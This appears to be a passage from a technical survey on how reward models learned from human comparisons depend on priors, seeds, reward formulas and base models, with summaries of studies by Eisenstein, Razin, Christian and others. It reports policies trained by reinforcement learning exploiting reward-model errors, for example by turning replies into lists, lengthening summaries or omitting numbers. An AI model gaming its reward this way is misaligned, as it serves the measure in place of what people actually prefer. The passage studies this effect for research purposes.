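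The covariance formula has no such gap if the analyst includes the correlation as a parameter. Giordano and colleagues did this in their advertising model. They assumed that the feature weights were independent, but kept the off-diagonal entry of the prior's precision matrix as a parameter, set to zero, so they could differentiate with respect to it. The largest effect among the parameters they list was about 0.07 posterior standard deviations per unit, so small departures from independence seem to have mattered little there. In the two-feature example at $\rho = 0$, the effect is two posterior standard deviations per unit of correlation.

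### Adapting the search to comparisons

Stephenson and colleagues assume that each observation is the function's value plus Gaussian noise. Several things change when the observations are human comparisons instead.

The quantity $F$ should be a difference between two rewards, because comparisons don't determine the level of a single reward. If the question is which of two answers ranks higher, zero is a natural threshold, because the ranking changes when the predicted difference crosses it.

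The posterior no longer has an exact formula, but the search only needs its approximate peak and the peak's response to a change of kernel. Let $K$ hold the kernel values for all the behaviours of interest, compared and new, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the log likelihood at the peak. The peak satisfies $\hat{\mathbf{f}} = K\mathbf{g}$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$d\hat{\mathbf{f}} = (I + KW)^{-1}\, dK\, \mathbf{g},$$

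where $W$ is the curvature of the negative log likelihood. A computer can follow this derivative from one kernel to the next, just as it does with Gaussian noise.

The developer can estimate the uncertainty in the kernel's parameters by resampling whole comparisons. Resampling whole annotators is safer, because one person's judgements tend to share the same quirks.

The distance test needs a bigger change, because it has to include the new answers. In the two-feature example, every comparison varies accuracy alone, so all correlations give the same prior for the compared differences, and the 2-Wasserstein distance between any two of these priors is zero. A correlation of 0.2, which is enough to flip the ranking of A and B, passes the test, but so does a correlation of 0.9. If the test uses the scores of A and B, the distance from $\rho = 0$ is 0.15 for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.71 for 0.9.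 These distances at least separate a mild change from a drastic one, but retuning the kernel on resampled comparisons gives no scale for judging them, because the comparisons contain no information about $\rho$.

For a linear head on frozen embeddings, the search has a simple answer. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights under the usual prior, which treats all directions alike, and let $g_0$ be the predicted score gap between two new answers. Split the difference between their embeddings into a part inside the queried region and a part $u$ outside it. The fitted weights are zero outside the region, so $u$ contributes nothing to $g_0$. Now suppose that the weight along $u$ has a prior correlation $\rho$ with the weight along $\hat\theta$, chosen with the sign that shrinks the gap. The prior inside the queried region is unchanged, and so are the evidence and the predictions for every compared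 pair. But the predicted gap moves by $\rho\,\|u\|\,\|\hat\theta\|$, so the smallest correlation that closes it is

$$\rho^* = \frac{|g_0|}{\|u\|\,\|\hat\theta\|}.$$

In the two-feature example, the gap is 0.4, $u$ has length 1 and $\hat\theta$ has length 2, so the formula again gives 0.2. When people care more strongly about the features they compared, $\hat\theta$ is longer, so a weaker correlation is enough to reverse a given gap. If the value is above 1, no correlation can reverse the ranking, but a prior with a nonzero mean outside the queried region still could.

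The hardest part to adapt is the judgement about beliefs. A person can look at random heart-rate curves and say whether they seem realistic, but nobody can do that with a function of 4,000 embedding coordinates. One could instead draw rewards from both priors with matched random numbers, use each draw to rank a list of real answers, and ask people whether either set of rankings looks absurd. People would find rankings easier to judge, but it might take many draws before anyone noticed a correlation of 0.2.

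A brief search found no published application of the kernel search or of power-scaling to a reward learned from human comparisons. Researchers still develop such rewards. For example, *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) assumes a kernel form for the reward and looks for an algorithm that uses this assumption to learn good behaviour from comparisons. Software may be part of the obstacle. *bayprior* (2026), a package for choosing and checking priors, notes that priorsense, the package by Kallioinen and colleagues, needs a model already fitted in the statistical language Stan. But the reweighting itself needs only posterior samples and the prior density, so a developer with a Bayesian reward head could do it in a few lines of code.

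Sensitivity analysis is harder for a full neural reward model because there is usually no posterior to sample from. Neither method can assess a change of base model, because no exponent or spectral density turns one pretrained network into another. Measuring how that change affects the scores requires training the reward model again.

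## Experiments that retrain a reward model with one thing changed

Retraining experiments directly measure how much a reward model depends on its prior. Researchers keep the comparisons fixed, change one part of the training setup, retrain the model and see how much its scores change.

The test data need to be unlike the training data, because held-out pairs of the same kind may not distinguish the priors, as in the two-feature example. Each setup also needs several runs, because two runs of the same setup differ by chance.

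Such experiments often find that reward model training is underspecified, a term that *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) takes from D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure is underspecified if the models it produces perform reliably on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but vary on data of other kinds.

### Changing an explicit prior

An explicit prior is the simplest assumption to change. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) changed one in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, for a learner that reads people's facial reactions. These reactions aren't comparisons, but the learner updates its prior with Bayes' rule, so the prior's effect is easy to see.

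Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. Picking up a passenger earned $6, hitting a roadblock cost $1 and hitting a parked car cost $5, and the researchers paid each viewer according to the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to predict from a viewer's face and head movements which of the three rewards had just occurred. A learner that doesn't know which object carries which reward can use these predictions to work out which of the six possible rankings of the objects is correct.

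Cui and colleagues started this inference from six priors. One was uniform, and each of the others gave a fixed share of the probability to a single ranking and split the rest evenly among the other five rankings. The favoured ranking was the correct one, its exact reverse, or the "second best", which puts the passenger first but swaps the two penalties. For each prior, they fed in predictions from held-out recordings in random order and repeated this 100 times.

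Under four of the six priors, the learner recovered the correct ranking after enough observations. The hardest prior to recover from put 90% on the second-best ranking and 2% on the correct one, so the second-best ranking started out 45 times as likely. A prior with 90% on the reversed ranking would create the same odds, but people's reactions distinguish the reversed ranking from the correct one much better. People often reacted differently to gains and losses, but their gestures around the two kinds of loss looked very similar.

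The number of observations needed to overcome the prior depends on how strongly each one favours the correct ranking. If each favoured it by a factor of 1.5, ten would overcome odds of 45 to 1. At a factor of 1.05, it would take 79. If people reacted identically to the two losses, the factor would be 1 and observations would never change the odds.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the inference is sensitive to the prior and recommend a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to use another. This advice works for a short, complete list of rankings but is harder to apply to reward functions, because a prior that is uniform over the weights on one set of features is generally not uniform over the weights on another.

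The reactions contained at least some information about every ranking, so this experiment mainly shows slow learning from weak evidence and can't show what happens outside the queried region. The recordings also came from the same game as the training data, and the taxi's behaviour in them didn't depend on what the learner inferred.

### Changing the starting weights of the head

Neural reward models usually have no explicit prior to change, but experimenters can easily change the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The smallest such change affects only the starting weights of the reward head.

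In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They stopped training early, froze everything except the head, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same pairs. They then scored answers from four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14.

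To rule out constant shifts, which don't affect rankings, Banerjee and colleagues also measured the reward gap between the better and worse answers in each pair. This gap also varied substantially between heads. We can't determine from its variance alone how often the heads reversed a ranking, because that also depends on the size of the gap.

They attribute the disagreement to limited data and to the randomness of training. Short training may explain a good deal of it. The heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with an optimiser that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by about 0.02 at most over the whole run. A common default for a layer with 2,048 inputs draws each starting weight from between −0.022 and 0.022. If the heads started from similar values, they kept much of their random start even in directions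 that the comparisons cover well. Longer training would shrink the disagreement in those directions, but it would leave the weights in unqueried directions where they began.

Because all ten heads read the same frozen features, the experiment also can't detect any dependence on the features themselves.

### Changing the fine-tuning seed

An earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), built ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random head, and the researchers fine-tuned every layer on human comparisons of summaries. They also gave each member a different random half of the comparisons, so the members differed in data as well as in starting weights. They tested the effect of this split on their smallest model and found no significant difference.

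They used disagreement between the ensemble's members to select 4,096 comparisons for training, hoping to find the ones that would improve the model most. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection.

To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its choice probabilities as the truth. This let them compare each ensemble's exact error on every pair with the disagreement among its members. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Members often agreed on a wrong prediction.

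Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they didn't test this by varying the pretrained model. They also noted that random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

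Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers then generated 16 new answers to each prompt and checked how often two models gave the same answer the highest score. By chance, this would happen 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy (mean and standard deviation) | Same top answer, same pretraining seed | Same top answer, different pretraining seeds |
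|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time in every row. Larger models didn't fix this. The gap between the last two columns narrows as models get larger, but mostly because models with the same pretraining seed agree less often. The fine-tuning seed therefore matters more in larger models.

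A third task, checking whether a summary is faithful to its source, used labels on single summaries instead of comparisons. Accuracy was again similar across seeds, at 86.7% ± 0.9, 88.3% ± 1.2 and 91.3% ± 0.5 for the three sizes.

Disagreement over the best answer matters less if both choices are good, and the detailed results for summaries suggest that they often were. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 16 summaries, its top choice scored 1.78 above the average summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that summary 1.58 above average, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.35 above.

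If the scores two models give to a prompt's candidates are jointly Gaussian with equal spread, the second model's average score for the first model's pick, measured from the mean, is the first model's own average score for that pick times the correlation between the two models' scores. Under this assumption, the correlation is $1.58/1.78 = 0.89$ between models with the same pretraining seed and $1.35/1.78 = 0.76$ between models with different ones. About 76% of the variation in scores between candidates is therefore common to all the models, about 13% depends on the pretraining seed and about 11% on the fine-tuning seed.

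We can check this against other data from the same study. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $c$ rank a random pair of candidates the same way with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin c$. This gives agreement rates of 85% within a pretraining seed and 77.5% across seeds. The observed rates were 86% and 78%.

The seeds account for about a quarter of the variation, which is enough to change the top pick most of the time. Picking the highest of many scores also favours answers whose scores happen to be too high, which is why each model scored its own pick higher than the other models did.

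Equal accuracy on the held-out pairs doesn't show that this disagreement comes from unfamiliar data. Two models that are each right on 70% of those pairs could disagree on as many as 60% of them, so some of the disagreement may already exist on familiar data.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser by reinforcement learning to get high scores from one of the reward models, and every 2,000 steps they had all the reward models rank five of its summaries. The rank correlation between reward models fell as training went on. It fell further when the penalty for leaving the starting policy was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models with the same one. We'd expect this if the summaries were becoming the kind that the human comparisons provide little information about. Part of the fall could also be because the five summaries may become more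 alike during training and so harder to rank consistently.

### What averaging over seeds fixed

If an error occurs under only one seed, averaging several models should reduce it. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with two kinds of five-model ensemble, one with different fine-tuning seeds and one with different pretraining seeds. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected answer beat an ordinary answer from the starting policy.

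| Reward model (3 billion parameters, average of member scores) | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The benefit was larger in some reinforcement learning runs. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the researchers halved the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting policy, from 0.05 to 0.025, which let the policy change more to increase its reward. The judge's score then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with five fine-tuning seeds, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with five pretraining seeds. Averaging over pretraining seeds had removed many of the errors that the policy would otherwise have exploited, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining.

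The judge learned from the same comparisons as the models it judged, so it isn't independent. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models, although the two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly when selecting the best of 32 assistant replies. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the researchers also found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

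### Errors that every seed shared

Averaging can't remove an error that all members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that policies picked up during reinforcement learning even when an ensemble with different pretraining seeds supplied the reward:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the comparisons were lists, and this rose to roughly half.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
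- These summaries also copied longer passages from the post.
- Summaries trained for faithfulness became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong.

Lists are the most revealing case for prior dependence. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected replies were lists equally often, at about 8%, so the data show no overall preference for lists. Yet the policies trained on three of the five members wrote lists about half the time, and so did the policy trained on the ensemble. Those members probably shared something that favoured lists, such as the architecture, the kind of pretraining text, or a feature that lists have in common with good replies. The comparisons may still have been informative, because people may have liked lists for some questions and disliked them for others.

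Length has a different explanation. People did prefer slightly longer summaries, and the reward models learned this preference from the data. But the models extended it far beyond the lengths that people had compared, without evidence from the data that longer summaries were still better.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Agreement between models trained from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that the human comparisons determine a score.

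The main limitation of every seed experiment is that a new seed changes the prior only slightly. The five pretrained models shared an architecture, a training objective and a source of text, and changing any of these could change the scores more. For the reward head, a new seed doesn't change the prior in the narrow sense, since it only draws new starting weights from the same distribution.

Seed experiments also don't show which of two disagreeing reward models is better. Deciding between them requires new human judgements or a judge that doesn't share the models' errors.

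### Changing how the model computes the reward

A larger change keeps the language model but replaces the formula that turns its output into a reward. The usual formula, a linear head on the embedding of the whole answer, gives an explicit reward model.

The alternative comes from DPO, which trains no separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives an implicit reward,

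$$r(x,y) = \kappa \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt. An answer scores highly if training has made the language model more likely to produce it. One can fit both kinds of reward model to the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

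Lin and colleagues also used each reward model to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO, and the explicit model improved the chatbot more. The chatbot's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

The models differed in training as well as in formula. The explicit models trained for one pass through the data, and the implicit models for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. Lin and colleagues tuned these settings for each type, which makes the comparison fair in practice but doesn't isolate the formula's effect.

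### Why the formula matters

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the difference by analysing how one training step on a compared pair changes the score of some other answer. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that the embeddings stay fixed.

For an explicit model, let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers and $\bar z$ the embedding of the new answer. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the new answer's score by

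$$\Delta r = \eta\,(1-p)\;\bar z^\top (z^+ - z^-),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The new answer's score rises if its embedding is more aligned with the preferred answer than with the rejected one. Its wording matters only through the embedding, so a paraphrase with a similar embedding gets a similar change.

For an implicit model, the individual tokens (words or parts of words) matter as well. The clearest case is an answer of one token. The language model has a list of weights $U_y$ for each token $y$, and the log probability of that token after prompt $x$ is $U_y^\top h_x$ minus a normalising term, where $h_x$ is the embedding of the prompt. The normalising term is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in a difference. If $U^0$ denotes the weights before training, the reward gap between tokens $a$ and $b$ is

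$$r(x,a) - r(x,b) = \kappa\big[(U_a - U_b) - (U^0_a - U^0_b)\big]^\top h_x.$$

Training the implicit model on a compared pair changes only the weights of the two tokens in that pair. If $a$ and $b$ never appeared in any comparison, their weights don't change and the gap is zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model therefore gets 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, however long it trains and however good its embeddings are. They also prove that an explicit model trained for long enough ranks unseen tokens correctly wherever the widest-margin separator of the training pairs does.

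This amounts to changing the kernel. The explicit formula relates two answers through their embeddings, as in the earlier linear-head calculation. With one-token answers, the implicit formula treats unseen tokens as unrelated to anything in the data, so nothing generalises to them. The explicit model's success depends on pretraining having placed similar answers close together.

In longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one token can lower that of others that fit the same place in a sentence. Training that makes "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely in a similar context, and training that makes "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely. The model can then rank the wrong paraphrase higher.

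Razin and colleagues tested this with short replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer replies such as "A truthful reply is yes", then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". Here they trained all the weights, including those that produce the embeddings. Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original wording, but on the paraphrases the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%, averaged over four language models and three seeds. The training set had only four agreeing and four disagreeing phrases, so this is an extreme case.

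### Results on ordinary preference data

They then ran larger experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4 instead of people, and another on RewardMATH, a set of solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
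|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The maths models are a very clear case of underspecification. The two kinds of model are equally accurate on held-out problems to within a tenth of a percentage point, but on maths from another benchmark, one is nearly perfect and the other is close to guessing, a gap nobody could have predicted from the held-out scores.

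After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Their theory predicts that explicit models will do better when the wording changes and the meaning stays similar, but it doesn't predict which will do better when the subject changes.

The result also differs from that of Lin and colleagues, who found similar accuracy on held-out data and a consistent advantage for explicit models elsewhere. The two studies used different test sets and training settings. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they varied the learning rate and $\kappa$, so it's unclear how much tuning contributes to the difference.

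### Rival explanations

Other researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because their task is harder. An implicit model is also a language model that can write answers, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can rank correct answers above incorrect ones and still rarely generate them. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\kappa}$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct answer now scores $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect, but the total probability of a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\kappa}$. If the reference model is right once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\kappa$ is 5, the new model is right at most 148 times in a billion.

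They confirmed this with a task where finding a solution is much harder than checking it. Given a graph, the model had to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit models distinguished valid from invalid cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. When asked to write a cycle, the implicit models never produced a correct one.

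Two other differences between the formulas could contribute to the gap between explicit and implicit reward models. An implicit reward depends on the embeddings of partial answers, which may be misleading, and it subtracts the log probability under a reference model. Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the embeddings of partial answers and implicit models without the reference term. The gap remained in both cases.

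They also tried a third type of reward model, whose reward is the probability that the language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. It handled paraphrases as well as the explicit models did. This fits the idea that reading a representation of the whole answer is what helps, although they trained this type with a different loss.

Unlike the seed experiments, these tests can show which model is right, because the test pairs have labels. But they can show this only for the kinds of answer in the test sets, and a developer who has labels for a new kind of answer could add them to the training data. Neither study can isolate the influence of pretraining. Both repeated their experiments on several language models, but Lin and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of such models isn't public, which makes it difficult to control for what the models learned before they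 saw any comparisons.

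## Value differences between released reward models

Base models from different companies can differ in architecture and pretraining text as well as in random seed. Developers have built many public reward models on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, so researchers can check whether the choice of base model affects the scores.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Any comparison of reward models depends on which answers they score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice with exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the reply to a question that calls for a one-word answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary.

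Researchers had ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, rank answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first, followed by "felicity" and other spellings of "love". A small Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, with "LOVE" and "LIFE" close behind. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, notes that the two models were trained on the same preference data.

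Christian and colleagues correlated the rankings of every pair of the ten models and found that models with the same base model had more similar rankings. According to the follow-up, base model accounts for about 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differ ($R^2 = 0.27$).

The 27% figure is for base model alone. Christian and colleagues also considered developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard. Their best regression explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for similarity of leaderboard position and only 0.05 for base model. But these ten models are a poor sample for separating the two effects, because any two fewer than five places apart on the leaderboard also share a base model. The 27% may therefore partly reflect differences in quality, and the 0.05 may understate the effect of the base model.

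They found another possible trace of pretraining. When the models scored answers to a question about the worst thing ever, eight of the ten gave higher scores to more common words, even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. Human comparisons seem unlikely to teach this, whereas a language model learns word frequencies in pretraining.

### Words of agency and communion

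The follow-up compares groups of words instead of single words, using two lists that psychologists coded by hand. The first, the Big Two dictionary, covers agency, meaning individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second covers the moral themes of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

The researchers had the same ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small wording changes such as "of all time" for "ever". For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

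When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave high scores to communion words whatever the question wouldn't show this reversal.

The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a lot. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

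The results for moral themes were less consistent. When scoring words for the best thing, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care reversed for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score such words higher or lower rather than a difference in values.

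Model size is a confounder, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. The 54 prompts also add little variety because they are rewordings of two questions.

### Looking for the difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference from their base models, the base models should show it before any reward training. The researchers checked the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the order again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Both the pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, showed this pattern.

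They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward, by applying DPO's implicit-reward formula to two models that nobody trained from one another. With $\pi_1$ as the starting model and $\pi_2$ as the result, the reward is

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt and $\beta$ sets the scale.

The raw log ratio works badly across a whole vocabulary because it can give high scores to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. If a fragment of code has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under one model and $10^{-6}$ under the other, its log ratio is 13.8, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 gets only 1.8. The researchers multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives 0.000007 for the code and 0.63 for the word. As a test, they trained a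 copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty", and the weighted score ranked all ten highest.

With Gemma 2 2B as the starting model and Llama 3.2 3B as the result, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token. A formatting mark scored lowest, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The pairings aren't independent, since models in the same family share much of their training.

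A reward model can inherit a language model's lower layers but not its log-probabilities, because a reward head replaces the layer that produces them. In the earlier calculation for a linear head, the angles between directions in the embedding acted as prior correlations between features. Something similar could carry these value differences over from the language model, but nobody has yet shown the mechanism.

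### Training matched pairs

Matching log-probabilities are only circumstantial evidence, so the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and the other from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair had the same comparisons and settings. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset. Four other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons in a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. All the models trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss for two passes over their data.

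In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints as the models moved towards each other, then stabilised about a third of the way through the run without closing. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "decision".

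The models were still learning when the gap stabilised. At step 4,000 of 9,578, the Llama-based model's ranking of all tokens had a Kendall correlation of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so roughly one in eight pairs of tokens changed order afterwards.

More comparisons helped, but it took about 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Runs with more comparisons also trained for longer, because each run went through its data twice in batches of 16. The smallest had about 1,600 training steps and the largest about 13,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more human judgements from that of longer training. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Full training might have moved the models further from their starting points.

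Two other results suggest that 100,000 isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from the other dataset.

The second result comes from a Llama–Gemma pair that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, yet the gap between the two models was still striking. These models keep the base model's output layer alongside the reward head, and a regulariser preserves their ability to generate text. The regulariser could also preserve the base model's values, just as a penalty on moving the weights acts as a prior. Nobody trained the same pair without it, so its contribution is unknown. The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" in the 2025 study also comes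 from models of this type, so it may be sharper than usual.

The matched runs show that the starting model matters, but not which part of its training is responsible, because both starting models had already been through instruction tuning. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that this stage can change a language model's values a great deal. They fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama model on two sets of example answers and measured the stance of its replies about immigration. Training on one set raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and training on the other raised it by 0.01. The log-probabilities of the pretrained models are therefore better evidence than the matched runs that the difference between agency and communion dates from pretraining.

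The researchers trained one model per setting with fixed random seeds, so their results also don't show how large a gap chance alone would produce. This uncertainty affects the exact threshold more than the direction of the difference, which also appeared in the released models.

### Outside the queried region or thinly covered

The queried region consists of differences in features, so "Love" and "Freedom" can fall inside it even though few annotators are likely to have chosen between them as complete answers. If one long reply stresses family and another stresses independence, a choice between them may affect the learned reward for both words.

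The preference data probably covers values only thinly, though. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances of preferred and rejected answers in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found only minor differences. Most pairs differed in things like verbosity, tone and writing style. The feature differences $d_i$ were therefore close to zero in the directions that correspond to values.

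They then generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training a language model on these pairs with DPO changed its stances substantially, which suggests that ordinary datasets had small effects partly because their paired answers differed little. Reinforcement learning with a reward model still barely moved the stances, probably because the training penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point.

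In the linear-head calculation, with a prior precision of 1 and $n$ near-even comparisons whose answers differ by $d$ along some direction, the prior keeps a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + n d^2/4}$$

in the estimate for that direction. If $d = 0.019$, the prior's share is 46% after 13,000 comparisons and 10% after 100,000. The narrowing between Llama and Gemma looks like thin coverage of this kind. A full network also changes its features during training, so the numbers are only illustrative.

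Thin coverage should make the gap between Qwen and Llama narrow slowly, but in the Skywork run it didn't narrow at all. Prior correlations like those in the two-feature example could explain this. The same comparisons can push two models apart on a feature if their priors link it differently to the feature people compared. If Qwen's features link communion to helpfulness more strongly than Llama's do, evidence about helpfulness could widen the gap.

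Human comparisons probably cover some of the difference between agency and communion thinly and some of it not at all, in proportions that depend on the base model. Adding a few thousand comparisons between replies that differ mainly in these values would test this. If coverage is the problem, these comparisons should close the gap between reward models much faster than the same number of ordinary ones.

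### Persistence in language models

Studies of language models, not just reward models, also find that a starting model's values persist through preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight a language model put on being informative, on being kind, and on appearing to be one or the other. They based these estimates on the language model's choices across many scenarios. In one scenario, someone tastes a friend's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars, and has to choose what to say.

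Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama were trained in eight combinations of model, dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and method (DPO or reinforcement learning). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen ended with a higher weight on being informative than Llama for every dataset and method. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness than HH-RLHF, but the choice of dataset didn't make the two models converge.

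The one exception was the balance between informativeness and kindness that the models tried to project, which under reinforcement learning was about 0.7 for both base models and both datasets. All of these runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is one of the ten in the studies of one-word answers and is built on Llama 3. A shared reward model can therefore reduce some differences between chatbots while passing on whatever values it inherited from its own base model.

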